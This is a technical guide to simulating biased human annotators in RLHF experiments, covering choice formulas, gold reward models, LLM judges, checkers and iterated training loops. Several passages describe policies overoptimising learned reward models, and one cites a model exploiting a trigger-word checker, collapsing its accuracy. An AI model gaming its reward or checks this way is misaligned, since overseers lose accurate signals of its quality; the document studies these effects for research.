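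Knowing the annotator's beliefs helps developers, but Lang and colleagues prove that the labels can still leave the true values undetermined. In the quotation example, values of 6 for a genuine quotation and −19 for an invented one also average to 1 at 80 per cent trust, so an annotator who strongly disliked invented quotations would produce the same labels. If some quotations looked only 50 per cent likely to be genuine, those comparisons would give a second equation and determine both values. When the labels do determine the values, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the result.

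In four small tests with synthetic annotators, ordinary reward learning never found the best policy, while learning that took the annotator's beliefs into account found it in three. Lang and colleagues attributed one of those three successes to luck. They also gave the learner the annotator's exact beliefs, which nobody could do for real annotators. A follow-up, *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025), shows that, in theory, a belief model need not match the annotator's exactly if it can represent every set of values and judgements that the true model allows.

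### Reliability that varies from pair to pair

An annotator who is reliable on everyday questions may be almost unable to judge answers about pharmacology. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*, a 2024 machine-learning workshop paper, adjusts the Bradley-Terry formula for how well an annotator's feedback is expected to match their true values. In a setting where annotators were likely to be unreliable, the adjusted preference models gave more weight to factuality than existing methods did.

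A simple way to simulate varying reliability is to give each pair its own k. If the bonus for confidence stays at 1.5, outside the brackets, the hedged but true answer wins 82 per cent of comparisons at k = 3 but only 21 per cent at k = 0.2. The bias then changes the outcome mostly on questions the annotator can't judge. A researcher who uses one average k for every question would miss this pattern.

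*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out that the gap between the answers matters as much as the annotator's skill. An annotator with k = 1 picks the better answer 73 per cent of the time when the gap is 1, and 57 per cent when it is 0.3. RLHF tends to make a policy's answers more alike, so labels could become less accurate over the rounds even if the annotators don't change. If differences in quality shrink faster than differences in confidence, a fixed bonus will also determine the choice in more of the pairs.

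Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, instead estimate a separate flip rate for each pair, using a logistic function of the answers' lengths, the text's predictability to the model, and the model's own scores. They assume that people judge soundly and that something such as a distraction or deliberate tampering then reverses the label. Their training method ignores a pair if its estimated flip rate is 50 per cent, and trains towards the answer that the annotator rejected if the rate is higher.

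These features don't change when the two answers trade places, so a simulated annotator built this way can make more mistakes on long answers but cannot favour the longer one. A flip rate also cannot reproduce every effect of a bonus. A rate of 76.5 per cent on hedged truths paired with confident falsehoods would match the 38 per cent in the example, but no flip rate can raise how often the annotator picks the confident truth from 73 to 92 per cent.

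*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) goes further and gives every comparison its own probability of reporting the true preference. The data alone cannot determine so many probabilities, so the method assumes that most comparisons are reliable and assigns low probabilities to the minority that fit badly. This is sensible when mistakes are scattered, but when annotators share a bias, the correct labels may be the minority. In the example above, the method could assign low probabilities to the labels from the 38 per cent who chose the true answer.

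### Mixed pools and changing biases

If only a share g of the annotators has the bonus, the recorded preference shifts in proportion to g, as in Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's formula. With b = 1.5, the confident falsehood wins a majority only when g exceeds about 65 per cent. With b = 5, which makes annotators with the bonus choose the falsehood almost every time, 33 per cent is enough. Researchers should therefore report how the bias is distributed as well as its average.

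*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) describes giving each annotator either a personal flip rate or a personal k, which can be negative for someone who reliably picks the worse answer. Both settings reflect how closely a person follows the common scores, so neither can represent someone who is right about most things but wrong about confident answers.

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) estimates a table for each annotator showing how often that person gives each label for each true preference. The method infers the true preferences from the same labels, so, like a majority vote, it cannot detect a bias that nearly all annotators share. It would rate the few annotators without that bias as unreliable.

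To model a bias that changes between rounds, the researcher replaces b with b_t, where t is the round. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists "annotator drift" as a common source of error in preference data and recommends calibration tasks and periodic audits to detect it. If the bonus in the running example grows from 0 to 1.5 in steps of 0.5, the hedged truth wins 73, 62, 50 and then 38 per cent of comparisons. If the bonus shrinks from 1.5 to 0 in the same steps, these percentages occur in reverse order.

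*Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025), a mathematical treatment of feedback that is biased only in certain contexts, replaces a changing bias with its average. The average bonus is 0.75 in both sequences, but they may have different effects in iterated RLHF because the policy trained in one round writes the answers for the next. The paper's analysis excludes this dependence between rounds by assuming independent draws. A researcher who simulates drift should run it in both directions.

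### The simulated teachers of B-Pref

Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, combined several of these terms in one program for testing preference-based training on simulated robots. Their "teacher" compares two short clips of a robot moving and knows the true reward for every step. It discards the pair if neither clip earns enough reward and calls a tie if the totals are close. Otherwise, it chooses with the consistency formula and may then flip the choice. Lee and colleagues changed one setting at a time.

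| Teacher | Rule | Biased in the sense used here? |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Always picks the clip with more reward | No |
| Stoc | Uses the consistency formula with k = 1 | No, errs mostly on close pairs |
| Mistake | Flips 10% of otherwise perfect choices | No, errs equally on all pairs |
| Skip | Discards pairs in which both clips are poor | No, but changes which pairs reach the reward model |
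| Equal | Calls a tie when the totals are close | No |
| Myopic | Discounts each earlier step by a further 10% | Yes, favours clips that end well |

Only Myopic has a systematic bias, which favours later steps. In a clip of 50 steps, the last ten carry 65 per cent of the weight, so a robot that stumbles early and recovers can beat one that moves well throughout and slips at the end. Someone comparing texts mainly by their closing sentences would make a similar error. In steady walking, though, the end of a clip probably resembles the rest, so the bias may rarely change a choice.

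Lee and colleagues tested two training algorithms and found that both often did badly with Mistake and Stoc, the teachers that give wrong labels at random. On a difficult four-legged walking task, Equal, which declines to choose between similar clips, and Skip, which declines to choose between poor ones, produced better results than Oracle, which always names a winner.

Skip and Equal also change during training because their thresholds are proportional to the current policy's average reward. As the robot improves, Skip requires better clips and Equal treats wider reward gaps as ties. With 50-step clips and 1,000-step episodes, an average reward of 200 per episode gives a threshold of 1, and an average of 800 gives a threshold of 4. If a researcher adapts these teachers for iterated RLHF, a change in the labels from one round to the next may come from the threshold.

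*RIME* (2024), a method for training on noisy preferences, later reused the Oracle, Equal and Mistake teachers. Success with these three shows that a method tolerates ties and accidental errors, but gives no evidence about whether it tolerates a bias that annotators share.

### When the reward model assumes the wrong annotator

The standard reward model has no term for a bonus, a miss rate or a mistaken belief. If annotators follow the bonus formula, a flexible reward model with enough data will learn kq + bf as its measure of quality, so the distortion in its scores is proportional to b. For more complicated human errors the relationship is less clear, and researchers disagree about how much a small error in the assumed model of the person can matter.

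Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, studied inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a person's goals from their actions rather than from preference labels. They proved that an arbitrarily small difference between a person and the assumed model can lead the learner to a badly wrong reward. But their proof changes the person's behaviour at exactly the actions in the dataset, a case they consider unlikely in practice.

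Reassuringly, they also proved that if both the real and the assumed behaviour satisfy a smoothness condition called strong log-concavity, the expected error in the inferred reward is at most a constant times the difference between the two behaviours. Roughly, the condition means that as a reward rises, an action that has become less attractive cannot become attractive again. Their simulations of short-sighted people, and of people with false beliefs about their surroundings, agreed with the bound. So did a test with ten people playing a spacecraft-landing game, in which the error in the inferred reward fell as the assumed model came closer to the players' behaviour.

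Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, object to how Hong and colleagues measured that error. Multiplying a reward by 1,000 changes its values greatly without changing which policies are best, while two rewards close to zero can be near each other and still rank all policies in opposite order. They add that Hong and colleagues assume a single best-fitting reward, which the data seldom identify, and that nobody has established when log-concavity holds. Using a measure based on how rewards rank policies, they conclude that very mild misspecification can cause very large errors. Their earlier *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) is somewhat more encouraging about the formulas used here, because it found the noisily rational model much more robust than one that assumes perfect choices.

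A measure based on rankings is more informative for annotator bias. A 0.1 bonus for confidence hardly changes the scores on ordinary pairs of answers, but a policy can move during training towards answers far more confident than any in those pairs.

There is less direct evidence from preference labels. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) generated labels with two rules. One compares the total reward in each clip, as B-Pref's teachers do, and the other compares how far each clip falls short of the best possible decisions. Each learning method did best on labels generated by the rule it assumes. The paper also reports that people do not appear to judge by total reward, so B-Pref's formula may misdescribe human choices even without an added bias.

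*Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) offers a partial remedy. Its training method converges on what annotators prefer if either the preference model or the reference policy is correct, so it offers no protection when annotators prefer a falsehood.

*Human irrationality* (2021) separates the harm done by a bias from the harm done by not knowing about it. In its simulations, the learner inferred the reward much less accurately when it wrongly assumed that the person was noisily rational. The kind of irrationality mattered far less, provided the learner knew which kind it faced. Some irrational behaviour made the reward easier to infer. A simulation of ordinary RLHF should withhold the bias formula from the reward model, because real developers don't have it. A second run that supplies the formula would show how much of the damage developers could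 avoid by knowing their annotators better.

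## Building the simulated annotator

The choice formulas require a quality score for each answer. Researchers can get this score from a gold reward model, a language model prompted to judge, questions with known answers, or a weak model trained to choose. Each source has errors, so the bias in the labels can differ from the bias in the formula. Researchers can measure the difference with a short test before training.

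### A gold reward model

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced human annotators with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters from an earlier OpenAI project. The policy wrote two answers to each prompt, the gold model scored both, and the higher-scoring answer was labelled as preferred. The researchers made 100,000 labels this way, held back a tenth for testing, and trained reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. Because the gold model defined quality, they could use it to score the trained policy and see when further training began to make its answers worse.

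The gold model should be much larger than the reward models that learn from it. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, explain that the size difference imitates human preferences that are too complex for a reward model to capture. They built an open version of the experiment with a 7-billion-parameter gold model and, in some runs, flipped a random quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement between annotators, which added noise but no systematic bias.

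Gao and colleagues' reward models barely beat chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 labels, whatever the size of the model. A simulation with 1,000 labels might therefore show no effect of a bias only because the reward model learned almost nothing.

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) updated the design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 labels. In some runs they always labelled the higher-scoring response as preferred, and in others they drew the label at random with the Bradley-Terry probability.

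To add a bias, the researcher adds a bonus b to the gold score of every answer with the chosen feature. The effect depends on whether the label always goes to the higher total or is drawn at random, with the higher total more likely to win. Suppose confident answers get a bonus of 0.3. If the higher total always wins, a confident falsehood beats every hedged truth that is better by less than 0.3 and loses to the rest. With random draws, the bonus has some effect on every such pair. A hedged truth that is better by 0.2 wins 48 per cent of the time instead of 55, and one that is better by 1 wins 67 per cent instead of 73. Random draws are usually the better choice for studying bias, since few people's judgements flip abruptly at a fixed threshold.

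The effect of the bonus also depends on the scale of the gold model's scores. A bonus of 1.5 determines the outcome of almost every pair if the scores have a standard deviation of 0.5, but very few if the standard deviation is 8. The researcher should divide the scores by their standard deviation before adding the bonus.

The researcher should add the bonus only during labelling. If the gold model's scores also include it when the researcher evaluates the policy, the evaluation will reward the bias too.

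A gold model's inherited biases can also distort the evaluation. Suppose the model already scores confident wording 0.4 higher, and the researcher adds another 0.5 to simulate annotator bias. The labels then favour confidence by 0.9, but the first 0.4 still counts as real quality in the evaluation, which therefore understates the harm. Gao and colleagues acknowledge a related limit, which is that their experiment contains reward-model error but no annotator error.

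A gold model works well for stylistic biases, such as length bias, when a researcher wants to vary the strength of the bias over many runs. It is a poor choice for studying hallucination because it has no list of true answers and may itself score a confident falsehood too highly.

### A prompted language model

In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) used OpenAI's language models to compare answers. A single GPT-4 prompt gave judgements too uniform to reproduce the overoptimisation that human labels caused, so they built a pool of 13 simulated annotators. Five used GPT-4, four used ChatGPT and four used an older model, Davinci003. The prompts differed in format, in the number of worked examples and in how many pairs the model judged at once. Two of the GPT-4 prompts stated a preference, one for long answers and one for short. They shuffled the two answers in each pair because the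 models often favoured whichever came first.

For training, Dubois and colleagues also flipped a quarter of the labels by replacing half of the models' judgements with coin tosses, which disagree with the models half the time. Using coin tosses also halved the cost, to about $6 per 1,000 labels, because the models judged only half of the pairs.

Pooling and flipping both dilute a bias. Suppose three of the 13 prompts instruct the model to prefer confident answers, and with those three it picks the confident answer 82 per cent of the time, while with the other ten it has no preference. Across all 13 prompts, the model picks the confident answer 57 per cent of the time. The flips reduce that to 54 per cent.

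In the DxHF study, Shi and colleagues separated scoring the answers from choosing between them. A language model scored each answer's helpfulness from 0 to 1, and the program then turned the two scores into a choice using the consistency formula, with k from 0 to 10. A researcher can reuse the stored scores with any k and add an exact bonus without running the model again.

Shi and colleagues compared four strategies for scoring:

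- The model scores each full answer.
- It scores every claim in the answer separately.
- It scores only claims whose relevance to the question is at least 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1.
- It does the same but also counts claims that closely match one in the other answer.

The scoring of claims may accidentally favour answers with more claims. Shi and colleagues describe an answer's score as the average of its claims' scores, but their printed formula adds the scores up. If their program also adds them, an answer with ten mediocre claims at 0.5 would beat one with six good claims at 0.8, by 5 to 4.8. They limited this effect by excluding pairs of answers that differed by more than 30 words. Sums would also produce wider gaps between answers than single scores between 0 and 1, so the simulated annotator would choose more consistently at the same k. That could explain part of the advantage they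 found for separate claims at low k.

The easiest way to bias a prompted judge is to add an instruction such as "prefer answers that sound certain", but nobody knows in advance how strong the effect will be. The instruction may also affect other judgements, for example by making the judge favour longer answers or give less weight to whether a claim is true.

### Biases of current language-model judges

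A judge also has biases that it was not instructed to have, and these have changed since AlpacaFarm. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) tested two language-model judges from 2024 and five from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. They changed one thing about a pair of answers and measured the share of verdicts that changed, then subtracted the share that changed when they sent the same prompt again.

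Swapping the order of the answers changed 37 and 21 per cent of verdicts beyond chance for the two 2024 judges, but at most 6 per cent for any 2026 judge. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a 2024 judge, favoured padded answers, while all five 2026 judges tended to switch away from a better answer once it was padded. An emotional tone or an invented citation changed the 2026 judges' verdicts about as much as the 2024 judges'. Some of the invented citations were implausible, so the judges may have been right to distrust them.

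Judges released at around the same time can also differ. *Judging the Judges* (2026) measured length preference on pairs in which one answer had been expanded, where a positive score means the judge favoured the longer answer. Llama 3.3-70B scored +0.44, Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.40, GPT-4o −0.04 and Claude Sonnet 4 −0.12. A researcher who chooses one of these judges for its price is therefore also setting the length bias of the simulated annotator. If the judge favours shorter answers, the simulation may miss the human preference for longer answers that it was meant to study.

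Lukassen and colleagues also tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each option instead of writing text. The typical one costs 1/37 as much as a 2026 language-model judge. At their prices, the sixty collections of 1,000 labels in the modest study described earlier would cost about $2 with one of these models, Jev, and about $440 with Claude Sonnet 5.5.

The cheaper models were more biased. All eight favoured one position, although every prompt told them to ignore the order of the answers, so an instruction may not be a reliable way to set a bias. Two of the eight, Clef and Perplexity Decider, are versions of Qwen3.8-27B. A claim that most people preferred the worse answer changed 27 and 26 per cent of their verdicts respectively, beyond the changes expected by chance, compared with 6 per cent for Qwen3.8-27B. Researchers should therefore test the exact judge they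 plan to use, even if they have already tested the model it was built from.

### Questions with known answers

For hallucination, the most dependable method starts with questions whose answers a program can check, such as dates or sums. The program marks each answer right or wrong, and the researcher then adds errors to these marks at a chosen rate. Most of this work concerns training that uses the program's verdict directly as the reward. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) describes a faulty checker by the rate at which it accepts wrong answers, which corresponds to the miss rate, and the rate at which it rejects correct ones.

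A researcher can turn such verdicts into preference labels by picking the accepted answer and tossing a coin when the verdicts are the same. If the errors in the two answers are independent, the probability of choosing a true answer over a false one is

P(true answer preferred) = 1 − (miss rate + false-rejection rate) / 2

If the simulated annotator never rejects a true answer and misses 45 per cent of falsehoods (the individual estimate for hedged ones), the true answer wins 78 per cent of comparisons. If it misses 82 per cent (the estimate for assertive ones), the true answer wins 59 per cent.

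*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) shows why a simulation needs a run in which the feedback is pure noise. The study trained a model on programming tasks with a checker that sometimes accepted wrong answers and rejected right ones, and varied both error rates from 5 to 50 per cent, using one random seed throughout. The highest average score during training was 0.892 with both rates at 5 per cent and 0.781 with both at 50. At 50 per cent the checker accepts right and wrong answers equally often, so its verdicts contain no information. Something else must explain the 0.781, perhaps what the model could already do or the choice of the best of many evaluations.

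These errors are random. To make them systematic, the researcher relabels a chosen class of pairs. Suppose 400 of 1,000 pairs contain a hedged truth and a confident falsehood, and the program changes 60 per cent of those labels to favour the falsehood, making 240 labels wrong, or 24 per cent of the total. A comparison run flips 24 per cent of all labels at random. Both sets are 76 per cent accurate, but the hedged truth wins 40 per cent of its comparisons in the first and 76 per cent in the second. The number of errors therefore can't explain any difference between the trained models.

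*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of faulty checkers and concludes that the structure of the errors matters more than their rate. It describes an experiment by Egashira and colleagues in which the checker accepted any answer containing a trigger word. When the trigger was "python", the model's accuracy fell from 85.6 to 0.6 per cent. A trigger that worked only half the time did not cause such a drop, because the model did not learn to exploit it. A simulated bias that applies to every confident answer may therefore have a very different effect from one that applies to half of them.

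The researcher must also decide whether the simulated annotator repeats the same error each time a question recurs. To imitate a lasting misconception, the program should draw the error once per question and reuse it. If it drew a new error each time, later labels could correct earlier ones.

The checker's own errors add to the injected ones. In one comparison reported by Gupta and Joshi, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4 per cent of correct mathematical answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model rejected 16.2 per cent of correct answers and accepted 33.6 per cent of wrong ones. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) describes the same tendencies. If a researcher adds a 20 per cent miss rate to that language model, 47 per cent of wrong answers will be accepted.

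In a study of confidence, rule-based checkers risk penalising hedging before the researcher has added any bias. For example, a rule that expects a bare year may accept "1889" and reject "In 1889, I think". Checkable questions also have short answers, so they can't reproduce cases where an annotator misses a false detail in a long explanation.

### A weaker model

A weaker model can simulate an annotator who cannot reliably judge the answers. Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025), in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision*, fine-tuned a small language model to pick the better of two answers. Each training example paired a reference answer with a worse one from a partly trained version of the same small model. The fine-tuned model then labelled pairs of answers written by a larger model. The tasks were school mathematics, database queries and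 following instructions safely, and the models ranged from 2 to 70 billion parameters. For comparison, they also labelled the mathematics pairs with a perfect checker, and with an even mixture of the checker's labels and the small model's.

Ye and colleagues argue that the resulting errors are systematic because they come from failures of reasoning. The main advantage of this construction is that the chooser does worse on questions that are hard for it, without a researcher having to list those questions or guess an error rate for each. The disadvantage is that the researcher has to measure the bias, because nobody set it. The training examples could also teach the chooser to recognise the style of the reference answers instead of their correctness, which would not help once both answers came from the larger model.

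A researcher can add a bias by relabelling some of the chooser's training examples, but can't easily predict how strongly the chooser will learn it. Adjusting the trained chooser's probabilities is more exact. The log-odds of a probability p are log(p / (1 − p)), which is the score gap that would produce p in the Bradley-Terry formula. Suppose a hedged truth has a 70 per cent chance of being chosen over a confident falsehood, which gives log-odds of 0.85. Subtracting a bonus of 1.5 for the confident answer leaves −0.65, which corresponds to a 34 per cent chance. The same adjustment works for typed decision models.

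The chooser's errors will probably change as the policy improves. Gupta and Joshi cite a checker without reference answers that recognised 68 per cent of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17 per cent from a stronger one, although the checker had not changed. In iterated RLHF, a researcher should measure the chooser again each round on the newest policy's answers, or the simulation may contain a growing, unintended bias.

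### Testing the bias before training

The test uses pairs of answers that differ only in the target feature, such as "The Eiffel Tower was finished in 1889" and "I think the Eiffel Tower was finished in 1889". Both are true, so the quality terms in the choice formula cancel. If the bonus is outside the brackets with k, the confident version should win with probability σ(b), and the researcher can work backwards from its observed share p:

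b = log( p / (1 − p) )

Suppose the intended bonus is 1.5, which should give the confident version 82 per cent of the labels. The simulated annotator labels 400 such pairs and picks the confident version in 280, or 70 per cent. The estimated bonus is log(0.7 / 0.3), or 0.85. Its standard error is 1 / √(400 × 0.7 × 0.3), or about 0.11. The 95 per cent interval runs from 0.63 to 1.06, entirely below 1.5, so the bias is clearly weaker than intended.

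The confident version should come first in half of the pairs. Suppose it won 79 per cent of the 200 comparisons where it came first and 61 per cent of the 200 where it came second, giving log-odds of 1.32 and 0.45. Their average, 0.89, estimates the bonus for confidence, and half their difference, 0.44, estimates the bonus for coming first. If the researcher had always put the confident version first, the estimated bonus for confidence would have been about 1.32. With 400 pairs, the interval around that estimate would have included 1.5, so the faulty annotator would have passed.

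Random flips need a correction too. If the flip rate is e and the share observed after flipping is p, the share before flipping is (p − e) / (1 − 2e). AlpacaFarm's 25 per cent flip rate would reduce the intended share from 82 per cent to 66 per cent. Without the correction, a correct bonus of 1.5 would be measured as 0.66. Running the test before adding the flips is simpler.

The formula does not work if the label always goes to the higher score, because the response with the bonus then wins every pair of equal quality, however small the bonus. With a gold model, the researcher should compare the two versions' scores without the added bonus. The average difference is the gold model's own bias.

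Researchers can use other pairs to check whether an instruction has changed judgments it was not meant to affect. In the invented example below, a researcher tests the same judge with and without an instruction to prefer confident answers. The intended shares are based on the assumptions that k is 1, that a true answer is better than a false one by 1, and that padding should make no difference.

| The answers differ only in | Share measured | Intended | Without instruction | With instruction |
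|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | Confident answer wins | 82% | 55% | 70% |
| Truth | True answer wins | 73% | 73% | 64% |
| Padding | Padded answer wins | 50% | 52% | 63% |

The judge already had a bonus of 0.20 for confidence, and the instruction added only 0.65. The instruction also reduced the weight on truth from 1.0 to about 0.6 and created a preference for padding. A model trained on these labels might hallucinate more because the judge gave less weight to truth, and the researcher would wrongly blame the bonus for confidence.

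Stronger wording might increase both the intended effect and the side effects. Removing the instruction and adding the bias in code is safer. If the judge gives scores or probabilities, the researcher can add the missing 1.3 to the confident answer's log-odds. If it gives only verdicts, the program can relabel a share of the pairs, but that share has to differ between classes of pairs. Among pairs of equal quality, relabelling 60 per cent of the hedged answer's wins raises the confident answer's win rate to the intended 82 per cent. When the hedged answer is true and the confident one false, the hedged answer wins 69 per cent of the time under the judge's own bias. Relabelling 45 per cent of those wins lowers its win rate to the intended 38 per cent, while relabelling 60 per cent would lower it to 28 per cent.

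The results are reliable only if the two answers in each pair differ in the intended way and no other. Lukassen and colleagues used an existing set of rewrites by GPT-4-Turbo and caution that an emotional rewrite may also make an answer less clear. Adding a fixed phrase such as "I think" changes less than having a language model rewrite the whole answer, but people should still read a sample to confirm that nothing else changed.

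When a test includes pairs of unequal quality, the feature should appear on the better answer in some pairs and on the worse answer in others. The typical decision model in Lukassen and colleagues' study was right on 66 per cent of the original pairs. Its accuracy rose to 81 per cent when they added an invented citation to the worse answer and fell to 41 per cent when they added it to the better one. A test with citations only on worse answers would have made a bias against citations look like good judgement.

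About 650 pairs are enough to estimate a bonus of 1.5 to within 0.2. Probabilities can provide more information than verdicts from the same number of pairs. In four of Lukassen and colleagues' tests, the typical decision model's probability moved by more than 10 points on roughly a fifth of the prompts without changing the verdict. A researcher who counted only verdicts would miss those shifts, but they would affect the training data if the program drew its labels from the probabilities.

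## Running several training rounds

Once the simulated annotator passes its test, the researcher uses it in several rounds of training. Wolf and colleagues offer a useful template because they varied the training loop and kept the annotator fixed. Their results describe the effects of repeated training without added annotator bias.

### The loop step by step

The loop begins with π_sft, the policy that comes out of supervised fine-tuning. Round k then has seven steps:

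1. The policy from the previous round, π_(k−1), writes two answers to each prompt. In round 1 this policy is π_sft.
2. The simulated annotator picks one answer in each pair.
3. The researcher stores the prompts, answers and choices as dataset k.
4. The researcher builds a training set from datasets 1 to k.
5. A new reward model, which starts from the same base model every round, learns from the training set.
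6. The researcher builds a reward function from reward models 1 to k.
7. The researcher picks a starting policy and trains it on the reward function, which produces π_k.

Wolf and colleagues compared several ways of building the training set, building the reward function and picking the starting policy.

The reward model's training set can contain only the newest labels, all the labels so far, or a sample from every round that totals the size of one round's dataset. With 1,000 labelled prompts a round, using all the labels gives the reward model 4,000 prompts by round 4, while the other two options keep it at 1,000.

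The reward function can be the newest reward model, the average of all the reward models' scores (an ensemble), or the lowest of those scores (worst-case optimisation). Suppose an answer in round 4 gets −1, 2, 2 and 3 from the four reward models, oldest first. Its reward is 3 under the newest model, 1.5 under the ensemble and −1 under worst-case optimisation. The ensemble and worst-case optimisation both require running every reward model on every answer. Averaging the models' parameters instead takes less compute, because it leaves a single model to run.

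The policy can restart from π_sft each round or continue from where the last round ended. Wolf and colleagues also tried a point in between:

start of round k = (1 − η) · start of round k−1 + η · end of round k−1

The formula applies to the policy's parameters. With η = 0.5, the policy starts a new round halfway between where the last round began and where it ended, and with η = 1 it starts where the last round ended. In the experiments that used this interpolation, the KL penalty measured the policy's distance from where it started the current round, so nothing directly limited how far it moved from π_sft over several rounds.

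These choices affect how long an annotator's past errors influence training. Suppose annotators favour confident answers in round 1 only. If the researcher pools all the labels, a quarter of the training set in round 4 still reflects that preference. If the researcher keeps only the newest labels but continues training the same policy, the policy may still favour confident answers because of its earlier training. If the researcher keeps only the newest labels and restarts from π_sft, the old preference can matter only through its influence on which answers the annotators saw later. A researcher should therefore use the same loop as the pipeline being simulated. For instance, pooling all the labels and restarting the policy matches the "periodic RLHF" that Asghari and colleagues defined.

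### The experiment

The policy was Pythia-410M, an open language model with 410 million parameters. Most of the reward models had 70 million parameters and some had 160 million. The gold model, which supplied the labels, had 7 billion. The prompts came from AlpacaFarm's 52,000 instructions, which were split into separate sets for supervised fine-tuning, labelling, reinforcement learning and testing, so the policy never trained on the 2,000 test instructions.

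In each of four rounds, the gold model labelled pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions. The reward model trained for five passes through its training set, and the policy then trained for 6,000 steps with a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO). Wolf and colleagues ran each configuration with eight random seeds, except the one that restarted the policy and used only the newest labels and reward model. They had enough computing time to run that one with only four.

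The KL penalty was very weak, with β at 0.0001. A policy that had moved 200 nats (the unit of KL divergence) from its reference would lose an average of only 0.02 points of reward. This suits a study of overoptimisation, which needs policies that optimise the learned reward too far. A bias study that copied the setting would measure bias in almost unconstrained policies, so it should also include runs with a stronger penalty.

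### What changed over four rounds

In round 1, the gold score fell below zero once the policy had moved more than about 200 nats from π_sft. By round 4, policies that restarted from π_sft kept a positive gold score even at that distance, regardless of which labels the reward model was trained on.

Pooling all the labels worked best. It was already ahead in round 2, and its advantage was clearest between 50 and 200 nats. Sampling from every round did slightly better than keeping only the newest labels. Combining reward models with 70 million parameters added little. By round 4, the ensemble and the worst-case score came close to pooling when the reward models had 160 million parameters.

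Restarting from π_sft was the most robust way to begin a round. Policies that continued from the previous round overoptimised again in round 2, and their average gold score stayed at or below zero in rounds 3 and 4. Wolf and colleagues attribute this partly to a loss of variety in the policy's answers after so much training. With the same label sampling, a restarted policy improved every round. Interpolated policies also improved steadily on average, but the seeds that had overoptimised badly never recovered. An average over seeds can hide such failures, so a bias study should report each seed separately.

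For most methods the gains levelled off after three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after four in every configuration.

Pooling may help partly because it provides more data. By round 4 the pooled reward model had four times as many labelled instructions as in round 1, and Wolf and colleagues do not report a single-round run with 4,000. Gao and colleagues had found that reward models barely beat chance with fewer than about 2,000 labels, so the collapse in round 1 may also be partly due to the small dataset. But quantity cannot explain everything, because the runs that kept only the newest labels did much better in round 4 than in round 1, although they still had only 1,000 instructions. This suggests that labels on the current policy's answers are more useful than the same number of old ones.

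Wolf and colleagues also looked for disagreement between the reward model and the gold model that average scores might not show. Every 300 training steps, they collected both models' scores on answers to the test instructions. They rescaled each set to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then calculated the maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of the difference between two distributions. The distributions moved closer at first but separated again as the policy moved far from its starting point. This happened in every round and fastest in round 1.

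A bias study should also compare the two models' scores answer by answer, because this measure does not depend on which answer received which score. Suppose half the test answers are hedged truths and half are confident falsehoods. If one model gives every truth 1 and every falsehood −1, and the other does the reverse, their score distributions are identical and the discrepancy is zero.

### Reward-model error without annotator error

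The gold model's labels counted as the truth throughout the experiment, so Wolf and colleagues measured reward-model error and could not observe annotator error.

If the gold model gave higher scores to confident falsehoods, the gold score would rise as the reward model learned to do the same, and this would count as an improvement in the experiment. The finding that repeated training rounds reduce overoptimisation is good evidence that fresh labels make reward models match their annotators' preferences more closely, but it does not show what happens when the annotators are mistaken.

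The same caution applies to the advice to pool labels. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point to evidence from supervised learning that a larger dataset does not reliably prevent a model from amplifying bias.

The rounds could eventually stop changing anything and still leave annotator bias in the reward model. In an appendix, Wolf and colleagues connect the loop to theory about predictions that alter what they predict. In that theory, a reward model is "performatively stable" if retraining it on the answers of a policy optimised against it produces the same reward model. Repeated rounds are certain to approach such a point only if, among other conditions, a small change in the reward model causes a small change in the policy's answers. Reinforcement learning often breaks this condition. Even if the rounds do settle, a reward model that perfectly predicts annotators who like confident falsehoods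 is as stable as one that predicts accurate annotators.

To use the experiment to study annotator error, the researcher adds the bias in step 2 and evaluates the policy against the unbiased standard. The other steps can stay the same, but one biased run is not enough.

### An unbiased comparison run

Policies drift over several rounds even when nobody has added a bias. In *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter model with three rounds of DPO, starting each round from the previous round's policy. A fixed 34-billion-parameter reward model supplied the labels. The policy's answers to a standard set of test questions averaged about 1,400 characters before training and 5,600 after round 3, nearly three times the length of GPT-4's. The researchers had not asked for longer answers, and many of the extra words were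 repetition.

The labels may be only partly to blame for long, uninformative answers. *AIPO* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) suggests that DPO itself contributes through exaggerated updates. When the policy writes both answers in a pair, they tend to be very similar, yet DPO still pushes their probabilities apart.

If Liu and colleagues had been simulating annotators who favour long answers, a single run would have led them to blame the annotators for all of the growth in answer length. A second run with an unbiased annotator would show how much of that growth occurs without the bias. Both runs should use the same prompts, number of labels, training steps and KL penalty, and each pair of runs should share a random seed.

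It helps to compare the policies at the same KL divergence from π_sft as well as at the end of training. If the biased policy makes more errors only because it has moved further from π_sft, the difference in errors will shrink at equal KL divergence.

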